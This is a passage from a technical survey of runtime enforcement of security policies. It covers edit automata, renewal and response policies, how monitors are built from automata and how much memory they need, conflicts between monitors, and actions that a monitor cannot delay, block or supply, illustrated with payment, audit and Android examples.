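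The automaton can avoid this problem only by no longer reading the target's actions. After processing some prefix σ′ of σ, it can enter an endless loop that inserts all the remaining actions of σ. Because it never waits for the target again, it never leaves an invalid finite output. This is correct only if σ is the sole valid run that continues σ′, because otherwise the automaton would overwrite some other valid run. The automaton must also be able to determine from σ′ that σ is the only valid continuation and what its actions are.

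Ligatti and colleagues proved in outline that this is the only exception. Some edit automaton enforces P̂, with every valid run unchanged, if and only if P̂(·) holds and every infinite run σ satisfies

P̂(σ) ⇔ (∀σ′ ≼ σ: ∃τ ≼ σ: σ′ ≼ τ ∧ P̂(τ)) ∨ (P̂(σ) ∧ C(σ))

Here C(σ) stands for the corner case: σ has a finite beginning σ′ such that

∀τ ≽ σ′: P̂(τ) ⇒ τ = σ

and the existence and actions of σ are computable from σ′.

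For example, suppose a device must either stay silent or send the same ping forever. The empty run and the infinite run of pings are valid, and all other runs are invalid. This is not a renewal policy, because the valid infinite run has only one valid beginning, the empty run. But a monitor can still enforce it. Only one valid run starts with a ping, so when the target requests its first ping, the monitor can produce that run by inserting pings forever. The result is correct even if the target crashes just after that request.

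The exception no longer applies once the target has a choice. If the device may send either of two signals, and any endless sequence of them is valid, a monitor that started its own sequence would replace the one the device was going to send. If the monitor waited to learn which sequence that was, it could never safely output anything. Ligatti and colleagues believe that the exception adds little to what edit automata can enforce, and it is hard to think of a practical program with only one permitted infinite sequence of actions.

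### Examples inside and outside the class

The construction is a natural fit for transactions. If a valid run consists of any number of complete, valid transactions, the monitor holds back each transaction's actions until the transaction is complete, then releases them. Such a policy is usually not a safety policy, because a half-finished transaction is invalid but the target can still complete it. It need not be a liveness policy either. For example, if every transaction that begins with `start; self-destruct` is invalid, no continuation can make a run that begins this way valid.

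Ligatti and colleagues state that every transactional policy is a renewal policy, but this holds only if the end of a transaction is recognisable. Suppose a pay followed by any finite number of browses counts as one transaction. In the run "pay, then browse for ever", every nonempty beginning is a complete transaction, so the run has infinitely many valid beginnings. But the policy rejects the run because it is a single transaction that never ends. This problem cannot arise if no complete transaction is the beginning of a longer one.

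One of their examples is a graphics program that may only configure and display windows. The program may take any number of steps to configure a window, but it must display that window before it configures another. This is not a safety policy, because a run with only configuration steps is invalid but can be repaired by displaying the window. It is not a liveness policy either, because an unrelated action would break the rule permanently. On a system where configuring and displaying are the only possible actions, the same rule is a liveness policy. It is a renewal policy on both systems, since a run can become valid again at each display.

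The audit rule, under which a program that does anything must eventually perform an audit, is both a liveness policy and a renewal policy. The monitor holds all actions until the first audit, then releases them and lets later actions pass immediately. It cannot make the target perform an audit. If none ever comes, the monitor outputs nothing, and the empty run satisfies the policy. The monitor guarantees that no work takes effect without an audit, so a program that audits only at the end of a long job has no visible effect until then. Without the exemption for the empty run, the policy would be "every run contains an audit". That is also a renewal policy, but no edit automaton can enforce it, because a target that requests nothing gives the monitor no opportunity to act.

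| Policy | Kind | Renewal policy? | Can an edit automaton enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never read a private file | safety | yes | yes |
| Complete every transaction, where some errors are beyond repair | neither safety nor liveness | yes, if the end of a transaction is recognisable | yes, on the same condition |
| Configure each window, then display it, and do nothing else | neither safety nor liveness | yes | yes |
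| Any activity must eventually include an audit | liveness | yes | yes |
| Every run contains an audit | liveness | yes | no, the empty run is invalid |
| Terminate | liveness | no, invalid infinite runs have infinitely many valid beginnings | no |
| Terminate and never read a private file | neither safety nor liveness | no, for the same reason | no |
| Never terminate | liveness | no, valid runs have no valid beginnings | no, and the empty run is invalid |

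No edit automaton can enforce termination, because the corner case applies only to valid infinite runs, and a policy that requires termination has none. Edit automata also cannot enforce nontermination, even on a system with a single action and therefore only one infinite run, because a target that stops before requesting any action has already violated the policy.

### Payments with numbers

Under the payment policy, one confirm settles every pay before it, but real payments usually need their own confirmations. Suppose instead that each pay carries a number and must eventually be followed by a confirm with the same number. This is still a liveness policy, since the target can always make a finite run satisfy it by adding the missing confirms.

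Consider a busy purchasing program that always starts the next payment before the last one is settled:

pay 1; pay 2; confirm 1; pay 3; confirm 2; pay 4; confirm 3; …

Every payment has a matching confirm, so the infinite run is valid. The table shows how the buffering monitor handles this run, and how it would handle it under the original policy if the actions had no numbers.

| Request | Payments still open | Output, numbered policy | Output, original policy |
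|---|---|---|---|
| pay 1 | 1 | nothing | nothing |
| pay 2 | 1, 2 | nothing | nothing |
| confirm 1 | 2 | nothing | pay; pay; confirm |
| pay 3 | 2, 3 | nothing | nothing |
| confirm 2 | 3 | nothing | pay; confirm |
| pay 4 | 3, 4 | nothing | nothing |
| confirm 3 | 4 | nothing | pay; confirm |

At least one payment is open at every point after the start, so the empty run is the only valid beginning. The monitor therefore releases nothing, even though the program does everything the policy requires.

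No other edit automaton would do better. After any nonempty beginning, the target may stop, so the output so far must be valid. The target may also continue as above, so the output must be a beginning of this run. Only the empty run satisfies both conditions. The corner case does not help, because the target always has many valid ways to continue.

Ligatti and colleagues describe the problem using resources that a program opens and must eventually close. Two resources are enough to cause it, without an unlimited supply of numbers. A program can open 1 and 2, close 1, open 1 again, close 2, open 2 again, and continue this way without ever having both closed at once. With a single resource the problem disappears, because opening and closing it forms a transaction.

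The buffering monitor is still sound for the numbered policy. It produces an infinite output only if the run reaches infinitely many moments when no payment is open, and then every pay has its confirm. It enforces the stricter rule that an infinite run must keep returning to such moments. An operator could adopt that rule explicitly and require the program to settle all its payments from time to time. The buffer would then hold at most the actions since the last settlement.

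The other remedy is to relax what counts as an unchanged run. If the payments are independent of one another, the operator may not care how actions belonging to different payments interleave. Two runs are then equivalent when each payment's own actions appear in the same order in both, and likewise the actions that belong to no payment. A monitor can now hold each pay n separately and output pay n; confirm n when confirm n arrives. For the busy program, it produces

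pay 1; confirm 1; pay 2; confirm 2; pay 3; confirm 3; …

This output is equivalent to the requested run, and no payment is open after any confirm. So a monitor that may reorder independent actions can enforce the numbered policy, which no edit automaton can enforce if it must output valid runs exactly as requested. This monitor is unsuitable where one payment depends on another, such as when payment 2 is possible only after payment 1 has freed some credit.

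No comparably simple boundary exists for equivalence in general. Ligatti and colleagues' condition requires a computable function that chooses, from the requests processed and the output so far, whether to output another action or suppress the current request. The resulting output must be valid, and it must be equivalent to the requested run whenever that run was valid. This amounts to describing the edit automaton in other notation, so it gives a designer no independent test. The renewal condition is still sufficient, because a run that comes out unchanged is equivalent to the original under any definition of equivalence.

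## What happens to a run that breaks the policy?

A monitor is needed because some runs are invalid, but the definition of enforcement allows any valid output for such a run, even an empty one.

### A payment that is never confirmed

The original payment policy requires that a confirm eventually follow every pay. A purchasing program may request one pay, then browse for the rest of the day without ever requesting a confirm. The buffering monitor releases what it holds only when the whole run so far is valid, so it withholds the pay and every browse after it, even though the policy does not restrict browsing.

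No other edit automaton does better if valid runs must come out exactly as requested. As with the numbered payments, the program may stop at any point or go on to a confirm, so the automaton can output no more than the longest valid beginning of the run.

A monitor that may reorder independent actions can release each browse action immediately and hold back only the pay action until a confirm arrives. If none ever does, outside observers see only the browse actions.

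*Predictive runtime enforcement* shows that a monitor with some information about the system's behaviour can immediately output some events that it would otherwise delay or block forever.

### Why a timeout changes the policy

An obvious remedy is to stop waiting after N steps. Let N be 2, and suppose the monitor inserts a confirm before the third action that follows an open pay, unless that action is itself a confirm. Now the program requests

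pay; browse; browse; browse; confirm

This run is valid. At the third browse, however, the monitor inserts a confirm, and its output becomes pay; browse; browse; confirm; browse. When the program's own confirm arrives, the monitor can pass it on, which puts two confirms in the output, or drop it, which leaves the only confirm in the wrong place. Either way, it has altered a valid run. A larger N doesn't help, because the policy sets no limit on how long a confirm may take, so for every N some valid run has its confirm later. Cancelling the pay at the deadline fails on the same runs.

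The timeout enforces a different policy, under which at most N other actions may follow a pay before a confirm occurs. If a run that stops before the deadline counts as valid, this is a safety policy, because nothing can repair a run once it has exceeded the limit, and a halting monitor could also enforce it. The earlier ten-step rule for releasing a resource treated a run that stopped early as invalid.

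An operator may well prefer the version with a deadline, but the written policy should then include the deadline, because the monitor will treat a slow confirm as a violation.

### Runs beyond repair

The stricter payment policy also forbids two pays before a confirm. Once a program has requested pay; pay, no continuation is valid, so transparency no longer limits what the monitor can do. Suppose the program sends a duplicate pay by mistake and then continues normally. The table compares the buffering monitor with one that drops the duplicate and carries on as if the program had never requested it.

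| Request | Output, buffering monitor | Output, monitor that drops the duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| pay | nothing | nothing |
| pay | nothing | nothing |
| confirm | nothing | pay; confirm |
| browse | nothing | browse |
| pay | nothing | nothing |
| confirm | nothing | pay; confirm |

Both monitors are sound and transparent, and treat every valid run identically. But after one mistake, one monitor drops a single action, while the other drops all six and everything the program requests later. A monitor that responded to the duplicate by inserting a hundred payments, each with its confirm, would also satisfy the definition.

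In *Towards Practical Enforcement Theories* (2009), Bielova, Massacci and Micheletti consider a hospital that dispenses drugs under a fixed procedure. If one doctor forgets a required entry, a standard monitor stops every drug request from every doctor. Bielova and Massacci (2012) object more generally that soundness and transparency do not distinguish a monitor that makes a small change to a bad run from one that discards the whole run.

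### The automata people write and the automata the theorems build

As an exercise, Bielova and Massacci tried to use a theorem by Ligatti and colleagues to prove that the edit automaton in the same paper's apple market example enforces the market policy. They failed, and concluded that the theorem and the example concern different kinds of automata.

In the market, take(n) means taking n apples and pay(n) means paying for n apples. The two actions may come in either order, and both orders count as equivalent. A customer who pays first may browse before taking the apples, but one who takes apples first must pay immediately or get the warning described earlier.

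The first obstacle was that the paper described this policy only in English, while the theorem needs a precise verdict on every run. So Bielova and Massacci wrote down the output they would expect for each of fifteen runs, and found that the English description did not determine all of them. For example, if a customer requests pay(1); browse; pay(2); take(2), it is unclear whether the customer can still take an apple for the first payment or the monitor should drop that payment. They then built part of the automaton that the theorem prescribes and compared its outputs with the ones they expected.

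| Requested run | Output expected from the description | Hand-drawn automaton | Constructed automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| pay(1); take(1) | pay(1); take(1) | take(1); pay(1) | pay(1); take(1) |
| take(1); pay(2); take(2) | pay(2); take(2) | warn | nothing |
| take(1); browse; pay(2); take(2) | warn; browse; pay(2); take(2) | warn; take(2); pay(2) | nothing |
| pay(1); browse; pay(2); take(2); browse | browse; pay(2); take(2); browse, on one reading | browse; warn | nothing |

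Neither automaton produces the expected output on any of the three invalid runs. The constructed automaton could never issue a warning, because no customer requests one.

To locate the difference, Bielova and Massacci defined several classes of edit automata:

- A *late automaton* only delays actions. Its output is always a beginning of the requested run.
- An *all-or-nothing automaton* is a late automaton that, at each request, outputs either everything it holds or nothing.
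- A *Ligatti automaton* for a policy is an all-or-nothing automaton that releases what it holds exactly when the run so far is valid.
- A *late automaton for a policy* outputs a valid beginning of the requested run if that run is valid. If the run is invalid, it may output something else.

They proved that the theorem's construction always yields a Ligatti automaton. The hand-drawn automaton is a late automaton for the market policy, but not a late automaton in general, since it adds warnings. They also class it among the automata that leave valid runs unchanged. This classification is a little generous, because the automaton reverses pay(1); take(1), so it preserves valid runs only up to the equivalence that the market allows.

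The theorem guarantees only that some edit automaton enforces the policy, so a programmer who writes one by hand still has to prove that theirs does. The theory also gives no guidance on repairs, because a policy in this sense only accepts or rejects a whole run. Bielova and Massacci describe the only fix available in theory as "amputation".

### Limiting the damage

Their 2012 remedy applies to policies whose valid runs consist of repeated iterations, such as one drug dispensation after another. The monitor removes the bad iterations and keeps the good ones. If each iteration of the purchasing program ends with a confirm, the run with the duplicate pay becomes browse; pay; confirm. The monitor discards the whole first purchase, including both pays, but lets later purchases through. This rules out the hospital's total stoppage. However, the policy's author has to specify where an iteration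 begins and ends, and accept that the monitor will discard a whole iteration for one mistake.

They also proposed a third requirement, predictability, alongside soundness and transparency. The idea comes from continuity in calculus, where a small enough change in a function's input causes only a small change in its value. Likewise, if a bad run is almost valid, the monitor should change it only slightly.

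How much this requirement rules out depends on how we measure the distance between runs. Under edit distance, which Bauer and colleagues used to compare suppression with insertion, different runs are at least one edit apart. The calculus definition of continuity would then accept every monitor that leaves valid runs unchanged, because "sufficiently close" could always mean "identical". A useful requirement needs a bound, for example that the monitor make at most k edits to a run that is one edit away from valid.

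Such a bound excludes the buffering monitor. Suppose a run consists of `pay; pay; confirm` followed by a thousand `browse` actions. Deleting one `pay` would make the run valid, and the monitor that drops the duplicate deletes only that action, while the buffering monitor deletes all 1,003.

No bound k is compatible with exact transparency under either payment policy. A pay followed by a thousand browses needs only one confirm to be valid, yet any edit automaton that outputs valid runs exactly as requested must withhold all 1,001 actions. The author has to relax either the bound or transparency, for instance by letting the monitor output browses before an earlier pay. Under the stricter policy, the monitor then withholds only the open pay. The author must also choose how to measure distance, and counting all edits equally may be a poor choice where an extra payment does more harm than a lost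 browse.

### Stating what a correction must preserve

A different approach is to specify what must survive the monitor's changes. Khoury and Tawbi (2010), in *Using Equivalence Relations for Corrective Enforcement of Security Policies*, require the output to be valid and equivalent to the requested run, even if that run was invalid. If A(σ) is the output for the requested run σ, the monitor must satisfy

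P̂(A(σ)) ∧ A(σ) ≅ σ for every run σ.

In Ligatti and colleagues' definition, if two runs are equivalent, a policy must accept both or reject both. This can't always hold under corrective enforcement, because each invalid run needs a valid equivalent to serve as its correction. Corrective enforcement instead counts two runs as equivalent if they do the same useful work, even if only one of them satisfies the policy.

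If some invalid run has no valid equivalent, no monitor can enforce the policy in this sense. Khoury and Tawbi proved that a coarser equivalence, one that treats more runs as the same, makes more policies enforceable. It also weakens the guarantee. If all runs are equivalent, a monitor can enforce any satisfiable policy by outputting the same valid run every time. At the other extreme, where only identical runs are equivalent, the monitor can't correct anything, so it can enforce the policy only if the target never violates it.

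Their main example concerns transactions. The author lists the valid ones, and two runs are equivalent if they contain the same transactions the same number of times. Suppose open; log; close is the only valid transaction, and the target requests

log; open; log; close; log; open; close; open; log; close

The run contains two complete transactions, so the monitor outputs `open; log; close` twice and drops the other four actions. The buffering monitor would output nothing, because no valid transaction starts with `log`.

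The list of transactions must be unambiguous. If `close; open` were a valid transaction as well as `open; log; close`, the monitor could divide `open; log; close; open; log; close` into two long transactions, or into one `close; open` between two fragments, and would have no basis for choosing. Khoury and Tawbi therefore require that no transaction can be formed from the end of one transaction and the start of the next. Each transaction must also be an unbroken block. If the listed transactions are `browse` and `pay; confirm`, the policy does not accept a `browse` between a `pay` and its `confirm`.

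Khoury and Tawbi also order runs, ranking one at least as high as another if it contains all the other's valid transactions. If the output only had to rank at least as high as the requested run, the monitor could complete the faulty open; close by inserting the missing log. Under equivalence, the monitor cannot make this repair, because it creates a third transaction.

The buffering monitor fits the same framework. Khoury and Tawbi call two runs prefix equivalent if they have the same valid beginnings. They use this relation to recover Ligatti and colleagues' result for renewal policies. They leave two other relations for later study, one for monitors that may add actions but not remove them, and one for monitors that may only reorder them. The table applies all four relations to the run with the duplicate pay (pay; pay; confirm; browse; pay; confirm).

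| What the output must preserve | A valid output |
|---|---|
| the valid beginnings | nothing |
| the complete transactions, here browse and pay; confirm | pay; confirm; browse; pay; confirm |
| every requested action in its order, with additions allowed | pay; confirm; pay; confirm; browse; pay; confirm |
| exactly the requested actions, in any order | none, since three pays need three confirms |

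The additions-only monitor produces a run that satisfies the policy, but the customer pays twice for the same purchase. Only someone who knows that the second pay action was a mistake could tell that the run is wrong.

Even a well-chosen equivalence may leave several valid corrections. Taleb, Hallé and Khoury (2023), in *A Modular Pipeline for Optimal Enforcement of Security Properties at Runtime*, found that the literature did not address how to choose the best one. Their model in *A Modular Runtime Enforcement Model using Multi-Traces* compares the corrections and selects the optimal one, so the policy's author also has to supply a criterion for ranking them.

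## How is a monitor built from a written policy, and how much memory does it need?

The general construction for renewal policies needs an algorithm that determines, after each request, whether the whole run so far is valid. An engineer would prefer a small machine whose current state gives the answer. Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier (2011), in *What can you Verify and Enforce at Runtime?*, give a procedure for building such a machine for any enforceable policy that a finite automaton can recognise. The procedure relies on a finer classification of policies than the split into safety and liveness.

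### The safety-progress classification

Manna and Pnueli introduced this classification for infinite runs, and Falcone and colleagues extended it to finite ones. The designer chooses a set ψ of finite runs, and a run passes a checkpoint whenever the part completed so far belongs to ψ. The designer also chooses a pattern that fixes how often a run must pass a checkpoint.

| Class | An infinite run is valid when | Example |
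|---|---|---|
| Safety | all its finite beginnings are in ψ | The program never reads a private file |
| Guarantee | at least one beginning is in ψ | The program performs an audit at some point |
| Obligation | it satisfies an and/or combination of safety and guarantee policies | The program never pays, or it performs an audit at some point |
| Response | infinitely many beginnings are in ψ | A confirm eventually follows every pay |
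| Persistence | all but finitely many beginnings are in ψ | The program eventually stops writing to the log |
| Reactivity | it satisfies an and/or combination of response and persistence policies | The program eventually stops writing to the log, or it empties the log again and again |

For the payment policy, ψ contains the finite runs in which no pay is waiting for a confirm. For the log policy, it contains the finite runs that do not end in a write.

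The classes form a hierarchy. Obligation contains safety and guarantee, response and persistence each contain obligation, and reactivity contains all the others.

### Which classes a monitor can enforce

Falcone and colleagues want the monitor to output the longest valid beginning of an invalid run, as the buffering monitor does. An invalid infinite run has a longest valid beginning only if it has finitely many valid beginnings. They therefore call a policy enforceable if every invalid infinite run has only finitely many valid beginnings. They proved that all response policies meet this condition, including all safety, guarantee and obligation policies. A persistence policy meets it only if it is also a response policy.

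The log policy fails the test. Consider a program that alternates between two actions for ever:

write; browse; write; browse; …

The run is invalid because the writes never stop, yet every beginning that ends in a browse is valid. The buffering monitor would release each write when the next browse arrived, so it would output the entire invalid run.

A monitor that waits longer before releasing writes would also fail. If the program browses forever after some write, the run is valid, so a transparent monitor must eventually release that write. The program can then write again, and repeat this to make the monitor output infinitely many writes. The monitor could avoid this only if it could identify the last write.

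Falcone and colleagues also count "every run contains an audit" as enforceable, because their more lenient definition allows an empty output, which an implementation can flag as incorrect. Ligatti and colleagues' definition excludes this policy because the empty run violates it.

### Response policies and renewal policies

Response and renewal policies both require an infinite run to pass infinitely many checkpoints, but under a renewal policy the checkpoints must be the valid finite runs. If a policy applies only to infinite runs, the designer can choose any checkpoints that give the right verdicts.

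The extension to finite runs removes most of this freedom. Under Falcone and colleagues' definition, a response policy accepts a finite run only if the run is in ψ and has arbitrarily long continuations in ψ. If an infinite run passes infinitely many checkpoints, every checkpoint is a valid finite run because the later checkpoints are its continuations. A response policy in this extended sense is therefore always a renewal policy.

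The numbered payment policy shows why the finite runs matter. Suppose there are only two numbers, and the program can reuse a number once it has confirmed the earlier payment. It requests

pay 1; pay 2; confirm 1; pay 1; confirm 2; pay 2; confirm 1; …

If we consider only infinite runs, this is a response policy. We can choose the checkpoints by waiting until payment 1 is not open, then until payment 2 is not open, marking a checkpoint there, and starting again. A run passes infinitely many checkpoints exactly when neither payment stays open forever, which is all the policy requires.

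In the run above, however, every confirm 2 marks a checkpoint, and payment 1 is open each time. Once finite runs also count, only moments with no open payment can be checkpoints, and this run has none after its start. The policy is then neither a response policy nor a renewal policy.

The policy still passes Falcone and colleagues' test for enforceability, which requires only that each invalid infinite run have finitely many valid beginnings. Every such run meets this condition because it leaves some payment open for ever. Their definition of a correct monitor also compares input with output only on finite runs, so a monitor can satisfy it and still hold back the entire overlapping run for ever, even though that run is valid.

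Falcone and colleagues conclude that the enforceable policies are exactly the response policies. The two-payment policy fits this conclusion only if a conjunction of response policies also counts as a response policy, and their proof does use automata that combine several response conditions. For a program that may run indefinitely, the renewal condition is the safer test of whether a policy is enforceable.

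### From an automaton to a monitor

The synthesis starts from a Streett automaton. This is a finite state machine with one transition for every action in every state, together with a list of pairs (Rᵢ, Pᵢ) of sets of states. It accepts runs as follows:

- It accepts an infinite run if, for every pair, the run visits Rᵢ infinitely often or eventually stays inside Pᵢ.
- It accepts a finite run if, for every pair, the run ends in a state that belongs to Rᵢ or Pᵢ.

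For a response policy, one pair with an empty P is enough. A persistence policy needs one pair with an empty R.

The procedure has four steps.

1. The designer draws an ordinary finite automaton that recognises the checkpoints and chooses a pattern such as "always", "at least once" or "regularly". A mechanical conversion then yields the Streett automaton. For the response pattern, the conversion keeps all states and transitions. It puts an accepting state into R if the automaton can go from there to a cycle that contains an accepting state.
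2. The designer checks that the policy is enforceable. With a single pair, this means looking at every set of states that a run could keep visiting for ever and be invalid. None of those states may accept a finite run. The log automaton fails because a run can alternate for ever between "last action was a write" and "last action was not a write", and the second state accepts finite runs.
3. An algorithm sorts the states by whether a run that ends there is valid and whether any continuation would change the verdict.
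4. The sorting determines one operation for each state.

| A run that ends in this state is | Can a continuation change the verdict? | Operation | Effect when the target requests a and the memory holds m |
|---|---|---|---|
| valid | no | off | output m; a, empty the memory and switch the monitor off |
| valid | yes | dump | output m; a and empty the memory |
| invalid | yes | store | output nothing and add a to the memory |
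| invalid | no | halt | output nothing and discard a |

At each request, the monitor moves to its next state and performs the operation of the state it has reached.

Two states are enough for the payment policy. In the state "settled", no pay is waiting for a confirm, and in the state "open", at least one is. A pay leads to "open", a confirm leads to "settled", and a browse changes nothing. The pair is R = {settled}, P = ∅. A run that ends in "settled" is valid but could become invalid, so the operation there is dump. The operation in "open" is store. The monitor never halts the target or switches itself off, because every finite run has both valid and invalid continuations.

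The stricter policy, which forbids a second pay before a confirm, needs a third state, "broken". A pay in the state "open" moves the monitor to "broken". No action leads out of "broken", so the operation for that state is halt. The table shows how this monitor handles a run with a duplicate payment.

| Request | New state | Operation | Output | Memory afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pay | open | store | nothing | pay |
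| browse | open | store | nothing | pay; browse |
| confirm | settled | dump | pay; browse; confirm | empty |
| pay | open | store | nothing | pay |
| pay | broken | halt | nothing | pay |
| confirm | broken | halt | nothing | pay |

The monitor's complete output is the longest valid beginning of the requested run, or nothing if no beginning is valid. Falcone and colleagues proved that the procedure achieves this on finite runs for every enforceable policy.

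The monitor for the policy "the program performs an audit at some point" uses the operation off. After the first audit, no continuation can violate the policy, so the monitor releases the actions it is holding and switches off, and it no longer slows the program.

The same sorting of states also gives a monitor that only reports verdicts. Reporting can be harder than enforcing. Pnueli and Zaks call a policy monitorable if every finite run can be continued in a way that settles the verdict permanently. The payment policy is not monitorable in this sense, because another pay or confirm can always change the verdict. An enforcing monitor can still handle it, because it acts on the verdict for the run so far.

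### How much the monitor has to remember

The payment monitor has only two states, but there is no limit to how much memory it may need. If the program requests a pay and then a million browses, the monitor holds 1,000,001 actions. If its buffer filled up, the monitor would have to release an unconfirmed pay or discard part of a run that might still become valid.

An edit automaton with finitely many states cannot have such a buffer, because its state is its only memory. Beauquier and co-authors determined what it can still enforce, and *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (Lanotte, Merro and Munteanu, 2021) states the result for regular policies, which are those a finite automaton can recognise. A finite-state edit automaton can enforce such a policy only if some automaton for the policy has a final state, where a run may validly end, on every cycle. That automaton can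 leave out dead states, from which no final state is reachable, because the monitor needs no memory to suppress everything.

The payment policy fails this condition because, in the state "open", the program can browse any number of times without reaching a final state. Suppose a monitor with finitely many states had to output each valid run exactly as requested. While the pay is open, the monitor can release neither the pay nor any later action. Because it has finitely many states, two different numbers of browses must leave it in the same state. If a confirm then arrives, its output is the same in both cases, so at least one output has the wrong number of browses.

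If every cycle in the automaton contains a final state, the memory stays bounded. Each action in the buffer led to a non-final state, and the automaton cannot have visited any of these states twice since the execution was last valid, because that would form a cycle with no final state. The buffer therefore never holds more actions than there are non-final states.

Adding a deadline puts the payment policy in this class. Suppose the policy allows at most N other actions between a pay and the next confirm, and still rejects a run that ends before the confirm. The automaton needs a non-final state for each count from 0 to N, so a buffer for N + 1 actions is enough. The operator gets this bound by changing the policy, as with any timeout.

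Lanotte and colleagues chose this class for programmable logic controllers, the industrial computers that operate pumps and valves. Each controller repeats a short scan cycle in which it reads sensors, computes and sends commands. Their algorithm turns a regular policy about scan cycles into a finite-state edit automaton. In a case study based on water treatment, they ran the monitors on separate programmable chips next to the controllers, simulated the plant in software and injected five pieces of malware. Their design depends on this separation because malware that takes over a controller could also disable a monitor running on it.

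Even a monitor that only halts the target must remember something about the past. Fong studied "shallow history automata", monitors that record which actions have occurred but not their order or number. According to Falcone and colleagues' summary of his results, these monitors enforce strictly fewer policies than ordinary halting monitors, but still cover some classical security policies.

For example, a shallow history is enough to enforce "no network traffic after the program has read a private file", since the monitor only has to record whether such a read has occurred. It is not enough for "never pay twice before a confirm". This policy allows another `pay` after `pay; confirm` but not after `pay; confirm; pay`. The set of past actions is {`pay`, `confirm`} in both cases, so the monitor cannot distinguish them. Fong generalised shallow histories to a range of monitors, ordered by how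 much of the history they keep. The monitors that keep the least can only ban certain actions outright.

### Checking monitors that run together

A proof that one monitor is correct does not cover what happens when another monitor changes the same run. Suppose an operator enforces the two-payment policy with two buffering monitors in a row. The first handles only payment 1 and passes its output to the second, which handles only payment 2. The program requests

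pay 1; pay 2; confirm 1

and stops. The first monitor releases all three actions when confirm 1 arrives. The second lets pay 1 through, then holds pay 2 and everything after it, including confirm 1. The world sees a lone pay 1, which violates the policy that the first monitor had enforced correctly. Reversing the order of the monitors only moves the problem to the run pay 2; pay 1; confirm 2.

A single monitor for both payments avoids the violation because it releases actions only when neither payment is open. However, it outputs nothing on the endless run of overlapping payments. The two monitors in a row would eventually output every action of that run, but their output would be invalid if the program stopped at the wrong moment.

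*Verifying Policy Enforcers* (Riganelli, Micucci and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar conflict on Android phones. Its monitors insert missing calls when an app misuses a shared resource. One policy requires an app to release the media player before the current activity (a component of the app) stops. Another requires the app to stop a player that it has started. Each monitor works correctly on its own. If both are active when the activity stops, the first may release the player before the second stops it. A released player cannot be stopped, so the second monitor's call raises an exception.

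A common remedy for conflicts between monitors is to give them priorities, so that when two respond to the same event, the one with the higher priority acts. Riganelli and colleagues argue that this is a run-time heuristic that may leave one policy unenforced. It can also miss conflicts between monitors that respond to different events. For example, releasing the media recorder on Android also releases the microphone, so a monitor for the recorder can disrupt one that manages the microphone.

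Their alternative is to check a set of monitors before activating it. The method translates each edit automaton into an input/output automaton, which separates the actions it receives from those it emits, and combines the results into one model. It then adds models of the app's lifecycle and of the rules for using each resource. A model checker, a program that explores a model's reachable states, tests whether all the policies still hold and whether the system can deadlock. In the example, release followed by stop causes a deadlock because the player's model has no transition for a stop after a release.

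Riganelli and colleagues applied the method to 25 Android monitors and found that some interfere with each other, including the two that enforce the media player policies. Developers can redesign the conflicting monitors, or users can avoid activating them together. All Android apps share the same lifecycle and rules for resources, so a set of monitors that passes the check is compatible in every app if the models describe Android accurately.

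## What is lost when some actions cannot be delayed, blocked or supplied?

The buffering monitor works only if it can pretend to the program that an action has happened. Ligatti and colleagues call this feigning. Their theorem on renewal policies assumes that the monitor can feign every action, and they list cases where it cannot.

### Actions that a monitor cannot fake

Their main counterexample is a program that sends an email, waits for a reply and then uses the reply in a way that may break the policy. To judge the whole sequence, the monitor would have to simulate sending the email, observe how the program uses the reply and cancel the email if that use is forbidden. But no reply will come until the email is actually sent, so the monitor must either send it before observing what follows or block it.

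The theorem does not account for this because the monitor in its model has the same computational capabilities as the system that observes its output, so it could work out the reply itself. That assumption fails for any action that needs an outside system, and for many tool calls by AI agents, some of which are irreversible.

Payments often raise the same problem as the email. Suppose the bank sends the confirm in reply to the pay. The buffering monitor holds the pay until it receives a confirm, but the bank cannot confirm a payment it has not received, so no purchase ever goes through. The monitor still meets the definition of enforcement, because the definition treats the requested run as fixed in advance, whatever the monitor outputs. Here the requested run is a lone pay, which the monitor may suppress.

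Ligatti and colleagues add two more cases. Time-dependent actions, such as an order to buy shares at the current price, may have a different effect if the monitor performs them later. A controller that must send a motor command at every step cannot wait at all. The monitor may also be unable to supply an action because it lacks a secret key the action needs. This matters most for actions that the monitor adds itself, such as a missing confirm, because when the program has already requested an action, the key may have come with the request.

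### Four degrees of control

David Basin and co-authors added the first of these limits to the theory in 2013. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2018) describes the 2013 model as a refinement of Schneider's. The monitor can still only halt the target, but actions are now either controllable, meaning the monitor can prevent them by halting the target, or observable, meaning it can only watch them. The passage of time is observable, and is represented as a series of clock ticks that no monitor can stop.

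A safety policy is then enforceable only if the monitor can always intervene in time. Every invalid run must contain a controllable action such that the run is valid before it and beyond repair after it. Compare two rules about payments:

- "No second pay within ten minutes of the first." A violation happens at the second pay, which the monitor can prevent, so it can enforce this rule.
- "A confirm within ten minutes of every pay." A violation happens when the clock passes the ten-minute mark. The monitor cannot prevent that, and if it had halted the target at the pay, it would also have stopped programs that were going to confirm in time.

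Khoury and Hallé divide actions more finely, by whether the monitor can block them and whether it can insert them.

| | The monitor can block it | The monitor cannot block it |
|---|---|---|
| **The monitor can insert it** | controllable, such as opening a file | insertable, such as an extra delay before a request |
| **The monitor cannot insert it** | suppressible, such as sending an email | observable, such as a clock tick |

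"Controllable" has a stronger meaning here than in Basin's model, because the monitor must also be able to insert the action. This table lists the email as suppressible, although Ligatti and colleagues call it unsuppressible. Both descriptions are reasonable, because a monitor can easily stop an email from leaving but cannot make it appear to have been sent and then supply the reply.

In Schneider's model every action is suppressible, and in Ligatti's every action is controllable. Khoury and Hallé's main theorem covers all mixtures of the four kinds, for monitors that must output valid runs unchanged. Its central part is the renewal condition with one extra clause, where C is the set of controllable actions:

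P̂(σ) ⇔ ∀σ′ ≼ σ: ∃τ ≼ σ: σ′ ≼ τ ∧ P̂(τ) ∧ (∀τ′ ≼ τ: ¬P̂(τ′) ⇒ the last action of τ′ is in C)

The extra clause requires the monitor to be able to block the latest action whenever a run is temporarily invalid, and to insert that action later. The buffer has to hold these actions. The full theorem also lets the monitor halt a run that can no longer be made valid, or take over a run that has only one valid continuation, if it controls the actions involved.

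Under the payment policy, a run is temporarily invalid after a pay and after each browse that follows an open pay. The clause therefore applies to pay and browse but not to confirm.

| Limit on the monitor | Can it enforce the payment policy exactly? | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| none | yes | hold each pay, and all that follows, until a confirm |
| it cannot insert a pay, because each one carries a code that soon expires | no, a pay that it holds is lost | refuse every pay |
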